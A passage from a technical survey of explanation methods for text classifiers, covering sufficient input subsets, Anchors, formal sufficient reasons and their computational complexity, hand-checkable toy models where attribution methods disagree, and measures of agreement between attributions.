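BackSelect first masks "slow", since that leaves the highest score, 0.6. With τ = 0.7, a search that stopped there would return all three words. The full search then masks "burn", which raises the score back to 0.8. FindSIS then returns {superb}.

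Carter and colleagues found such a dip in a network that reads handwritten digits. As BackSelect masked the pixels of a 9, the probability of "9" fell below the threshold of 0.7 and later rose above it again. The subset found after the dip was smaller and easier to interpret than the one found before it.

### What the two propositions guarantee

Proposition 1 in Carter and colleagues' paper states that masking any single token of a subset brings the score below τ, and that the subset is the smallest sufficient one BackSelect passed through. The first part holds because BackSelect always masks the token whose loss lowers the score least. If masking that token makes the subset insufficient, masking any other token would have done so too.

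Condition 2 is stricter, because it also covers the removal of several tokens together. If the score of "slow burn" in the table were 0.65 instead of 0.5, BackSelect would mask "superb" first and never test that word alone. FindSIS would then return all three words. Proposition 1 would still hold, since masking any one of them brings the score below 0.7, but condition 2 would fail because "superb" alone scores 0.8. Checking condition 2 in full would take a lot of computation, as a subset of 20 tokens has about a million smaller subsets.

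By Proposition 2, masking the whole collection brings the score below τ, provided that some tokens lie outside the collection. This is condition 3, and it follows almost directly from the stopping rule. Masking only part of the collection can also change the decision. In "not bad, superb cast", masking "superb" and "not" is enough, although the collection also contains "bad".

Carter and colleagues also prove which subsets SIS finds for some simple functions. If the score is an increasing function of a weighted sum, the first subset consists of the tokens that contribute most relative to the mask, and no other subset of the same size scores higher. Occlusion with the same mask also ranks these tokens highest. If the score is the highest output of several detectors, each of which responds to a separate group of tokens and reaches τ only when its group is complete, SIS returns every group as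 its own subset. The classifier for "not bad, superb cast" works this way. If the score is the lowest of those outputs, all the groups must be present, and SIS returns them as one subset.

### What the user has to choose

The threshold can change the number of subsets. At τ = 0.85, "not bad, superb cast" has only one, {superb}, because "not bad" scores 0.8. At τ = 0.95 the method doesn't apply, since the full review scores 0.9. Carter and colleagues used 0.7 for digits and 0.85 for the aroma ratings of beers. For DNA, they set the threshold in each data set at the 90th percentile of the network's predictions on test sequences. With two classes, the subsets found at a threshold of 0.5 are enough to preserve the label, while those found at a higher threshold also keep the prediction confident.

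If the fully masked text already reaches τ, SIS returns nothing. Carter and colleagues argue that such a decision is a kind of default, which no particular feature of the input explains. This seems right, but it means SIS may return nothing for a decision that depends on something being absent from the text, as in the earlier "John" example.

The user must also choose the mask, or baseline. Carter and colleagues found that masking with an average value changed the scores by roughly as much as masking with values sampled from the data. For DNA, they gave each of the four bases a weight of 0.25, which is also a standard way to encode a base that the sequencing machine could not read.

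### What separate subsets leave out

SIS never puts the same token in two subsets. This keeps the output short, because the number of overlapping subsets can be very large. If a classifier labels a review positive whenever it contains at least five of ten particular words, a review with all ten has 252 minimal sufficient subsets, but at most two of them can be disjoint.

But two sufficient subsets may share a token. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, give the example of a rule-based model that rates the taste of a beer from the review "Tastes good, refreshing." Either {Tastes, good} or {Tastes, refreshing} is enough for the model's score of 0.6. SIS returns one of these subsets and masks its tokens, including "Tastes". The remaining adjective then has no aspect of the beer to describe, so SIS never finds the second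 subset.

The choice between "good" and "refreshing" can depend on how the search breaks ties. Masking either word leaves the score at 0.6, so a search that masks the leftmost word in a tie keeps "refreshing", and one that masks the rightmost keeps "good". Carter, Jain and colleagues noticed that the pixels their search kept for one real image classifier clustered along the bottom border, and traced this to how the search broke ties.

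### Random replacements and Anchors

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) classifies methods by how they replace the tokens outside the subset. SIS uses a fixed mask. Some other methods draw replacements at random and require the decision to stay the same most of the time, while others require it to stay the same for every replacement within some range.

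Anchors, a method from 2018, keeps a set of words, called an anchor, and replaces the other words at random. An anchor's precision is the probability that the prediction stays the same under these replacements. An early version of the method, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), looks for the shortest anchor with a precision of at least 1 − ε. It can't compute precision exactly, so it runs the model on random samples and chooses an anchor that is precise enough with high probability.

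Suppose each word of "not bad, superb cast" outside the anchor is removed with probability ½, and the label is positive when the score is at least 0.7. Both {superb} and {not, bad} have a precision of 1. Anchors returns the shorter one, so the user doesn't learn that "not bad" would also have been enough. The required precision has to be high. If it were only 0.7, {bad} alone would qualify as an anchor for the positive label, with a precision of 0.75, because "superb" or "not" remains in three quarters of the samples.

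Anchors also measures a rule's coverage, which is the probability that a random variant of the text contains the whole anchor. In the example, coverage is ½ for {superb} and ¼ for {not, bad}. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) explains that, because of how Anchors samples text, maximising coverage amounts to choosing the shortest anchor. *A Sea of Words* (2022) proves that Anchors gives meaningful results for simple if-then classifiers, but can omit a word that the rule depends on if the text repeats it enough times. If sampling drops each word with probability ½, at least one of five copies survives in 97% of samples, so the prediction holds up without the word in the anchor.

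### Training a network to choose

SIS and Anchors start a new search for every text. Learned selectors such as L2X instead train a second network in advance to pick out the important tokens. Carter and colleagues consider the need for this extra network a disadvantage, and the quality of its choices depends on how well it was trained. Camburu and colleagues add that L2X returns a single subset, so it can't show that a prediction had two independent reasons.

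Bassan, Eliav and Gur build the selector into the classifier. Their network has a second output that gives each token a number between 0 and 1, and the tokens at or above 0.5 form the subset. During training, the network makes a second pass over the input with the tokens outside the subset replaced. The training objective rewards correct labels, agreement between the two passes, and small subsets.

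They trained such networks from BERT on film reviews and on SNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then compared the resulting subsets with those that SIS and Anchors found for ordinary BERT classifiers. "Sufficient" in the table is the share of subsets that kept the label when BERT's mask token replaced everything else:

| Method | Reviews: tokens kept | Reviews: sufficient | SNLI: tokens kept | SNLI: sufficient |
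| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchors | 1% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| SIS | 23% | 98% | 13% | 49% |
| Built-in selector | 29% | 98% | 39% | 96% |

On reviews, SIS does as well as the built-in selector with fewer tokens. Its 49% rate on SNLI is oddly low, because a subset from SIS passes this test by construction if the search and the test use the same mask and the threshold is high enough to fix the label. The rate suggests that the masks differed, the threshold was too low, or SIS often returned no subset, so it is weak evidence against the search itself. Anchors was not designed to find subsets that are sufficient under a fixed mask.

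The built-in selector takes about a thousandth of a second per text, compared with 15 to 23 seconds for SIS. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both tasks. However, the selector explains only the network trained with it, so developers can't use it to explain a classifier that is already in use.

A second version, trained with random replacement words instead of the mask token, kept 50% of the tokens in reviews and 54% in SNLI. In an experiment on digits, Bassan, Eliav and Gur found that the selector kept an arbitrary half of the image when the penalty on size was very weak. The selector may have done something similar with text, in which case the highlighted half would be weak evidence of what mattered.

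### Reasons that hold whatever the other tokens are

The strictest methods come from logic. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, give the example of a journal whose software rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. These two facts are a sufficient reason because, as long as they hold, no change to the other features can alter the decision. Many papers call a minimal set of such facts an abductive explanation. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that the guarantee applies to the predicted class, while the classifier's confidence may still vary.

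In "not bad, superb cast", "superb" and "not bad" are each sufficient reasons, because the invented classifier has no word that can cancel either. A trained classifier usually has many such words, so "superb" is unlikely to guarantee the prediction if "terrible" and "boring" may replace the other words. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, observe that with unlimited replacements the only sufficient reason is often the whole text. Practical methods therefore limit how far the embeddings of the other words can move, so the user has to choose a range instead of a mask. *FAME* (2026) also defines its explanations for neural networks this way.

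Strict sufficiency simplifies the search in one respect. If a set of tokens settles the decision whatever the others are, it still does after a token is added, because fewer tokens are free to vary. So the score can't dip and recover as it did with "superb slow burn". *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, which goes through the features once. It drops a feature if a verifier (a program that proves statements about a network's outputs) can show that the rest are still sufficient. One pass satisfies condition 2 in full.

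The subset found still depends on the order in which features are tried. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes between sufficient subsets from which nothing can be dropped and those that are the smallest possible. {not, bad} is only the first kind, because {superb} is smaller. On images of digits, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues got explanations averaging 153 pixels when they tried to drop the least sensitive pixels first, and 231 when they went through the image in its ordinary order.

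### How hard the smallest subset is to find

Each way of treating the other tokens leads to a different computational problem. Barceló and colleagues worked out the strict case for networks with yes-or-no inputs. Bassan, Eliav and Gur extended it to other kinds of input and added the fixed mask and random replacements:

| Other tokens | Checking one subset | Finding the smallest subset |
| --- | --- | --- |
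| Fixed mask | One forward pass | NP-complete |
| Random values | Estimate from samples | NP^PP-hard |
| Every allowed value | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

No known algorithm solves NP-complete or coNP-complete problems quickly in every case. Problems in the other two classes are probably harder still. Under the strict definition, even checking a single subset is hard, because one counterexample is enough to show that the subset is not sufficient. With ten free positions and a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁴ texts to rule out. Finding the smallest subset also requires a search over subsets.

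Sufficient subsets are easier to check and find for simpler models. Barceló and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier, checking whether a subset is sufficient and finding the smallest sufficient subset both take polynomial time. For a decision tree, checking also takes polynomial time, but finding the smallest sufficient subset is still NP-complete.

Accepting a nearly smallest subset doesn't make the problem easy in the worst case. Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that, with a fixed mask or random values, it is NP-hard to guarantee a subset within a factor n^(1−ε) of the smallest, for n features and any ε above zero. Returning the whole input is within a factor n of the smallest non-empty subset, so this rules out almost any useful guarantee. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) adds that when the random values come from a data set, no fast algorithm can find even a subset from which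 nothing can be dropped, unless P = NP. These worst-case results explain why SIS guarantees so little about subset size, but they don't show that its subsets are large on ordinary reviews.

### Proofs for real networks

La Malfa and colleagues made the strict version workable for small text classifiers. They let each word's embedding move anywhere within a box around its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary, and search for the smallest set of words that preserves the label when held fixed. One of their two algorithms proposes a set of words to keep, and a verifier either proves the set sufficient or finds a change to the other words that flips the label. If the label flips, any valid explanation must contain at least one of the changed words. The algorithm then proposes the smallest set that includes a changed word from every flip found so far, and repeats until the proof succeeds.

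The developer can also use their method to answer the question about "eastwood", by forbidding certain words, such as names, and searching for an explanation without them. If none exists, some allowed change to the names alone flips the label. La Malfa and colleagues found that one network's classification of some reviews depended in this way on the names of film-makers or characters.

The method has severe practical limits. The networks tested had at most 20,000 parameters, compared with about 110 million in the standard BERT, and the texts had at most 100 words. In one test on short inputs, the second algorithm's average running time rose from 8 seconds to 42 minutes when the embeddings were allowed to move ten times as far.

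La Malfa and colleagues also checked whether anchors satisfied the strict definition. On sentences from film reviews, anchors for a fully connected network had an average precision of 0.996, but only 12.5% were provably sufficient. For a convolutional network, the average precision was 0.995, and no anchors were provably sufficient. An average over random samples can easily miss a rare counterexample. The boxes also contain many points that aren't the embedding of any word, so some of these failures may come from inputs that no text could produce.

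Bassan, Elboher and colleagues speed up the proofs by shrinking the network. They merge neurons that behave alike and keep track of the largest error this could cause. A subset that is provably sufficient for the small network is then sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, they restore some of the neurons and try again. This cut the average time by 36% to 56% on three image data sets, although explaining a traffic sign still took nearly three hours. In their one language test, on a small medical-safety benchmark, the time fell only from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds. That test varied an embedding of the whole sentence, so the explanations probably consist of coordinates of that embedding, which a reader can't highlight in a text.

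They also tested SIS on the same images and could prove its subsets sufficient for 22% of digits, 6% of traffic signs and none of the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. Bassan, Eliav and Gur had reported 98% for SIS on digits, even though they let the other pixels change by up to twelve times as much. The two studies used different networks and different tests. Bassan, Eliav and Gur searched for a change that would flip the label and counted a subset as sufficient if they found none, which can overstate the true rate. A verifier that relies on approximate bounds can understate the rate, because it may fail to prove that a sufficient subset is sufficient.

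## Why can explanations of the same prediction differ when none is mistaken?

When two methods disagree about a large network, one of the results may be wrong. Integrated gradients may have been run with too few steps, or a subset search may have missed a smaller subset. But the methods also disagree about functions of two or three inputs, where we can rule out such errors by working out the scores by hand.

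### Three models small enough to check by hand

In each model below, an input is 1 when its token is present and 0 when a mask replaces it. The text being explained contains all the tokens, and SIS uses a threshold of τ = 1.

The model min(1, x₁ + x₂) is the saturated network of Shrikumar and colleagues. Either token alone gives the full output, as with "superb" and "wonderful" in the earlier review. In x₁·x₂, neither token affects the output without the other, as with "not" and "bad" in "not bad". In x₁ + x₂ − x₃, two words of praise outweigh one complaint.

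| Model | Gradient | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | Shapley value | SIS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | {x₁} and {x₂} |
| x₁·x₂ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | {x₁, x₂} |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₃ | 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, −1 | {x₁} or {x₂} |

The gradient column also shows the gradient × input scores, since every input is 1. A gradient norm would remove the minus sign and give all three tokens of the last model the same score.

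The zeros in the first row are correct because the output is saturated. SIS masks one token, which leaves the output at 1, and then the other, which brings it to 0. The token it masked last forms one subset, and the token it masked first forms a second, because it also scores 1 alone.

Every method picks both tokens of x₁·x₂, but the scores differ in size. Removing either token reduces the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each a score of 1, for a total of 2. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value split the output of 1 evenly. They also give ½ and ½ in the first row, so someone who saw only these scores could not tell whether the classifier needed both tokens or just one. Occlusion and SIS give different results for the two models.

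The third model is linear, so all the attributions agree. SIS first masks the complaint, which raises the score from 1 to 2. Masking either word of praise then lowers the score to 1, so a tie-break determines which one is masked. The remaining word reaches τ alone and becomes the first subset. The other two words together score 1 − 1 = 0, so the search ends. SIS therefore returns one word of praise and omits both the complaint and the other word of praise, even though masking that other word in the full text would lower the score to 0 and change the decision.

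Carter and colleagues state that, for models of this form, every token that reaches the threshold alone gets its own subset, which here would give both {x₁} and {x₂}. Their stopping rule prevents this, because the complaint is still among the remaining tokens and cancels the second word.

The strict definition from logic requires the decision to hold whatever the other tokens are, so it gives {x₁, x₂} instead. Fixing x₂ alone is not enough, since x₁ might be absent and x₃ present. Two definitions of a minimal sufficient subset can therefore give different subsets even for a sum of three terms.

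### Needed, or enough

Occlusion tests whether a token is necessary for the output, while sufficient input subsets (SIS) looks for tokens that are sufficient for it, so the two methods can differ without either being wrong. For example, suppose two tokens are both present, so x₁ = x₂ = 1. Either token alone is enough to keep min(1, x₁ + x₂) at 1, so each is sufficient and neither is necessary. The product x₁·x₂ falls to 0 if either token is removed, so both are necessary and neither is sufficient alone.

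*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) traces the confusion to two meanings of "important". A token can be necessary, meaning that the prediction will change if the token changes, or sufficient, meaning that the prediction will stay the same as long as the token stays. In the paper's example, "I hate women", a good hate-speech detector should treat "women" as fairly necessary, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but not as sufficient, because a text can mention women without being hateful.

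They estimate a token's necessity and sufficiency by rewriting parts of the text with a gap-filling version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on neutral posts. Necessity is roughly how often the prediction changes in rewrites without the token. Sufficiency is roughly how often the prediction stays the same in rewrites that keep the token but change other words.

Balkır and colleagues applied this to six BERT classifiers, using hateful test sentences about women or Muslims. For two classifiers trained to detect abuse, on data sets known as Founta and Davidson, the SHAP library's approximate Shapley values for the word "Muslims" were almost the same. The other scores were not:

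| Training data | SHAP | Necessity | Sufficiency | Neutral or positive mentions of Muslims flagged as abuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founta | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |

A developer with only the SHAP scores would have missed a large difference in how the two models treat harmless sentences. But the match between sufficiency and false alarms is less impressive than it looks, because keeping "Muslims" and filling the rest with neutral text often produces a harmless sentence about Muslims, which is very close to the case in the last column.

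Necessity was associated with a different kind of error. The group names had the lowest overall necessity for the Founta abuse classifier, which flagged 37% of insults aimed at objects such as cauliflower. The classifier for which they had the highest necessity flagged none. These results cover only six classifiers and two groups, but they fit the idea that one score per token mixes two properties.

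*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) also measures necessity and sufficiency, but with counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that get a different label. A feature's necessity is how often changing it produces a counterfactual. Its sufficiency is how much the success rate of the search for counterfactuals falls when the search cannot change that feature. Both measures depend on the search, so they aren't directly comparable with the scores from rewriting.

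*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) cites a proof that, under the strict logical definitions, the minimal sufficient sets and the minimal sets whose alteration can flip the decision determine each other. Each set of one kind is a minimal set of tokens that overlaps every set of the other kind. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), the sufficient sets are {x₁} and {x₂}, and only altering both tokens flips the decision. For x₁·x₂, the sufficient set is {x₁, x₂}, and altering either token flips the decision. A complete list of either kind therefore contains the same information. Some of that information can be lost when a method returns only one set or reduces the list to one number per token.

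### Two correct explanations of one review

Camburu and colleagues argue that even a trivial model can have two correct explanations for one prediction. Their model scores a review by the first rule that applies:

1. If the review contains "very good", the score is 0.9.
2. Otherwise, if it contains "nice", the score is 0.7.
3. Otherwise, if it contains "good", the score is 0.6.
4. Otherwise, the score is 0.

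The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" scores 0.9, and its minimal sufficient subset is {very, good}. The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". "Nice" therefore gets about three times as much credit as "very", although the rule that set the score doesn't use "nice".

Each word's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score across the six possible orders of adding the three words. "Very" contributes only if "good" is already there. It adds 0.3 in one order and 0.2 in two others, for an average of about 0.117. "Nice" adds 0.7 in three orders and 0.1 in a fourth, for an average of about 0.367. This difference reflects how the model behaves when "good" is removed from the review. The score falls only to 0.7 because "nice" is still there, while "very" adds nothing on its own.

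Camburu and colleagues conclude that both explanations are correct. The minimal subset contains the tokens crucial to this prediction on the full review. The Shapley values average each token's contribution over many partial versions of the review.

Human intuition doesn't settle whether Shapley values or minimal subsets give the better explanation. In an earlier user study, Lundberg and Lee asked participants to divide money that three people had earned according to the highest score any of them achieved. The scores were 5, 4 and 0. Participants divided the money 3, 2 and 0, which matches the Shapley values, whereas the minimal subset would contain only the top scorer. Camburu and colleagues object that the study doesn't report how many people took part or what instructions they received. Sharing money also prompts people to think about fairness, which Shapley values were designed to capture,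 and they may not think about it when asked why a classifier chose a label.

Each kind of explanation can also mislead. Another of their models rates a beer by adding the scores for its appearance, smell and taste and capping the total at 1. For "an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", it adds 1, 0.6 and −0.6. The minimal subset is {amazing, appearance}, which hides that the smell and taste scores cancelled out. The Shapley values include all the words but give "good" 0.40 and "bad" −0.23, so the cancellation is hard to see there too. Occluding "bad" doesn't change the rating, because the total rises from 1 to 1.6 and the model caps it at 1.

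Removing words can also create effects that have little to do with the original text. A third model rates only the smell by linking each opinion word to the nearest aspect of the beer. It gives "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" a score of −0.3 because of "peculiar". But if a mask replaces "Tastes", the model links "horrible" to the smell. "Tastes" therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.26, twice the size of the value for "peculiar". The minimal subset, {peculiar, smell}, avoids this effect.

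In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the Shapley values are more helpful than the minimal subsets. A model that rates the taste has two minimal subsets, each containing "Tastes" and one "amazing". The second "amazing" is about the smell, but the model links it to the taste once masks replace "smell" and the first "amazing". The Shapley values are 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second.

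### Several truths, or an incomplete question?

In the film review example, both explanations are calculated from the same undisputed facts, the model's scores for the eight possible combinations of "nice", "very" and "good". One calculation finds the smallest set of words that scores 0.9 alone, and the other divides the 0.9 among the words by averaging over orders. The question "Which words mattered?" is incomplete because it could be a request for either. These examples therefore don't seem to show that there are several truths about the model.

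A small change in the score that SIS has to explain can remove much of the disagreement, even with the same model and review. On this review, SIS returns {very, good} at τ = 0.9. At τ = 0.7 it also returns {nice}, because that word alone reaches the threshold. At τ = 0.6 it returns {good} and {nice}, the two words with the highest Shapley values, and leaves out "very".

The framework in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* leads to a similar result. It gives a set of tokens S one penalty for how far the output moves when only S remains, and another for how far the output stays from the baseline output when S is missing. A weight α between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

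α·|f(x) − f(S)| + (1 − α)·|f(without S) − f(nothing)|

For Camburu and colleagues' review, {very, good} has penalties of 0 and 0.7, because the remaining word, "nice", still scores 0.7. The set {nice, good} has penalties of 0.2 and 0, because "very" alone scores 0. With a limit of two words, {nice, good} is the best set if α is below 7/9 and {very, good} is the best if α is above it, so the two supposedly competing truths are both correct answers to the same problem, for different values of α.

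Occlusion, Shapley values and SIS rely only on a classifier's outputs, so they can't determine which process produced those outputs, however accurately they are computed. The program checked for "very good", found it and stopped, so "nice" played no part. If faithfulness means reflecting the process, as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, {very, good} looks like the only correct explanation. A second program could check all the rules and return the highest score among those that apply. It would give every text the same score as the first program, although it would use "nice" in computing the score for this one. All three methods would therefore give identical results for the two programs.

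Part of Camburu and colleagues' argument still holds. Nothing in the model determines whether its user should care about sufficiency, necessity or an average, so the user has to decide. Even when the question is precise, it can have several correct answers, as with {x₁} and {x₂} in the first toy model. They are also right that two kinds of explanation can be more useful than one. For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the subset {nice} together with Shapley values of 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good" suggests that "nice" was enough, and that "good" would have mattered if "nice" were absent.

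An explanation can still be mistaken. A Shapley estimate from too few samples is wrong by its own definition, and so is a "minimal" subset that contains a smaller sufficient one. The removal artefacts are different because the method correctly measures what the model does with the masked text, but the user wanted to know about the original.

### What each attribution fixes

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight attribution methods are all ways of fitting a linear model to the network near the input. The methods differ in which altered inputs the linear model has to fit, and in whether it must match the network's outputs or its slopes. Six of the eight are:

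| Method | Altered inputs | What has to match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Tiny random shifts of the input | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | The whole input, scaled by a factor just below 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | The whole input, scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Occlusion | Masks that single out one token at a time | Outputs |
| LIME | Random masks, with more weight near the original | Outputs |
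| KernelSHAP | Random masks, with Shapley weights | Outputs |

For example, in the model min(1, x₁ + x₂) with both tokens present, removing one token has no effect, but removing both lowers the output by 1. Occlusion scores each token 0, which is correct for removing one token but misses the drop when both go. Integrated gradients scores each token ½, so the scores add up to the correct drop for removing both but wrongly predict a drop of ½ for removing one. No pair of scores is right in every case, and the best compromise, ⅓ each, is off by ⅓ in all of them.

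Han and colleagues prove a general version, which they call a no free lunch theorem. However well an explanation fits one set of altered inputs, there is another set on which its largest error is at least the distance between the network and the best linear model. If the network is linear, that distance is zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any error. For other networks it does, but the proof builds the second set around an input chosen to make the explanation fail, so it doesn't show that two popular methods will differ much on an ordinary review.

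They also tested the methods on tables of health and credit data, changing the features that each method ranked as least important and measuring how much the prediction moved. Each group of methods did best on the kind of change it was built to approximate. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best when they replaced these features with zeros, and the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added random noise.

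Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method by checking whether it exactly recovers a network that is itself simple. On continuous data, this criterion favours the plain gradient over gradient × input, because a linear model's gradient is its weights. But the criterion is not neutral about what an explanation should show. In the example of the two investments, Ancona and colleagues wanted each investment's contribution to the total, which the weights alone don't give.

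The advice is also hard to apply to text. Han and colleagues recommend gradients for continuous inputs and masks for binary ones, and they consider none of the eight methods suitable for inputs with many discrete values. Text fits all three descriptions because its embeddings are continuous, each token is either present or absent, and each position can hold any of thousands of words. Someone explaining a text classifier therefore has to decide which kind of change they care about before they can use the recommendation. The framework also leaves out SIS, which doesn't fit a linear model.

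### How much comes from the baseline

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, attribute most disagreement to the baseline. They trained a network on simulated data in which the outcome is X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, and X₂ averages 2. With a baseline of zero, a value of 2.1 for X₂ contributes about 2.1. With the average as the baseline, it contributes about 0.1. Changing the baseline can therefore move a feature from the top of the ranking to near the bottom. Across many inputs, however, the scores for X₂ under the two baselines rise and fall together.

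In further simulations, most methods with a suitable baseline gave scores that correlated strongly with the true effects. Plain gradients did not, because they measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input.

This is good evidence that baselines matter, but it probably understates the other causes of disagreement for text. The simulated outcomes were sums of separate feature effects, and Koenen and Wright leave interactions between features to later work. The toy models all use a baseline of zero, yet the methods disagree about the first two because the tokens interact. Words in a sentence often interact too, as "not" and "bad" do.

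A single method can also give different explanations of the same prediction when its settings change. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection in radar images, treats this as part of the same problem. It adds that different baselines can serve different scientific questions, so the variation is not necessarily an error.

### Checking a disagreement before interpreting it

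Sarpong and Commey organise attribution methods by five choices:

- what it means for a feature to be absent
- which baseline to compare with
- which path to follow from the baseline to the input
- which altered inputs to use
- what quantity to pass back through the network, for methods such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

The first choice is whether to replace an absent word without regard to the rest of the text or to average over the words that are likely given the rest. Suppose that "San" and "Francisco" always occur together in a data set, and that a classifier uses only "San". With the first approach, the Shapley value gives "San" all the credit. With the second, "Francisco" is as informative as "San", so each word gets half the credit, even though the classifier ignores "Francisco". Balkır and colleagues ran into a related problem when they used BERT to fill gaps.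 BERT often predicts the missing word correctly, which makes predictable words look unimportant.

Sarpong and Commey propose four steps for investigating a disagreement between two methods:

1. Check that both explain the same output, such as the same class's logit, and score the same units, such as whole words.
2. Compare their baselines and what they mean by an absent feature.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget, for example with more samples or more integration steps.
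4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three checks leave no difference that could explain it.

The four scores for "eastwood" would fail at the second step because the methods don't share a baseline. The developer would need to rerun LIME with enough samples and integrated gradients with enough integration steps, both using the same baseline, before a difference between their scores meant much.

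Sarpong and Commey also state a stronger principle, that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their baseline, path, altered inputs and notion of absence. Otherwise, they hold, it reflects those choices. This goes too far, because two methods that share all of these choices are often the same calculation, and any remaining difference is then likely to be an approximation error. Under this principle, almost no disagreement could be informative.

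Occlusion and integrated gradients follow different paths, but if a model adds up a separate contribution from each token, both methods return exactly those contributions. So if they use the same output and baseline and still differ by more than the approximation error, the tokens must interact. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), the occlusion scores add up to less than the total change in output, which suggests redundant evidence. For x₁·x₂, they add up to more, which suggests joint evidence. The four-step check would correctly classify both cases as substantive, since it doesn't require the paths to match.

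For a comparison with SIS, the check also requires the threshold and the tie-breaking rule. Without the threshold, a reader couldn't tell whether {very, good} and the pair {good}, {nice} came from different models or from the same model at τ = 0.9 and τ = 0.6.

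## How far do the methods agree on trained text classifiers?

The toy models show that gradients, occlusion and subset searches can disagree without any of them being in error, but they don't show how often this happens in trained classifiers. Researchers have measured this mostly for attributions, and their results depend on the classifier and on how they measure agreement.

### Measuring agreement

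In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists what they would count as a disagreement between two explanations of the same prediction. Of these, 21 named a different set of top features, 19 named opposite signs and 18 named a different order among the top features. All but one thought scores from different methods were not directly comparable. The usual measures therefore compare ranks, sets of top tokens or signs.

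These measures can diverge even on a very short text. Suppose two methods explain why a classifier labels "superb cast but dull plot" as positive, and give these invented scores, ranked by size without regard to sign:

| Token | Method A | Method B | Rank in A | Rank in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| superb | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| cast | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 5 |
| but | 0.1 | 0.3 | 5 | 3 |
| dull | −0.7 | 0.8 | 2 | 1 |
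| plot | −0.2 | −0.2 | 4 | 4 |

Kendall's τ looks at every pair of tokens. If C pairs have the same order in both rankings and D pairs have opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D)/(C + D)

Here C is 6 and D is 4, so τ = 0.2. Spearman's ρ is the correlation between the two columns of ranks. Without ties, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6·Σdᵢ²/(n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between token i's two ranks and n is the number of tokens. The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 0.5. Both measures run from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, and average 0 for random rankings.

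Top-k overlap is the share of each method's k highest-ranked tokens that the other method also has in its top k. Sign agreement counts only the shared tokens whose signs match, and rank agreement only those in the same position:

| k | Top-k overlap | Sign agreement | Rank agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| 3 | ⅔ | ⅓ | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | ⅘ | ⅕ |

A researcher could therefore report that these two explanations agree completely (top-2 overlap) or not at all (top-1 overlap).

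Kendall's τ gives the order of "cast" and "but" as much weight as the order of "superb" and "dull", and three of the four reversals are among the three weakest tokens. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) argues that τ is often misleading for this reason. Top-k overlap ignores the weak tokens, but it tends to grow with k. Two random selections of k tokens from a text of n tokens share k/n of their tokens on average, and the overlap is always 1 when k = n.

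### Agreement over whole rankings

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, computed τ over all the tokens in each input. They trained two kinds of classifier, a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on five data sets. Two data sets, IMDb and SST-2, contain film reviews to label by sentiment. The other three contain pairs of sentences, and the classifier must judge how they relate. On 500 random test inputs from each data set, they compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, and two SHAP methods based on the last two, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP.

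The average τ was 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT, leaving out the comparisons between a method and its own SHAP relative. A τ of 0.11 means that two methods put about 55% of token pairs in the same order, when random rankings would manage 50%. The first two rows below average the published figures by type of task:

| Comparison | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All methods, sentiment | 0.66 | 0.10 |
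| All methods, sentence pairs | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| LIME and integrated gradients, IMDb | 0.65 | 0.11 |
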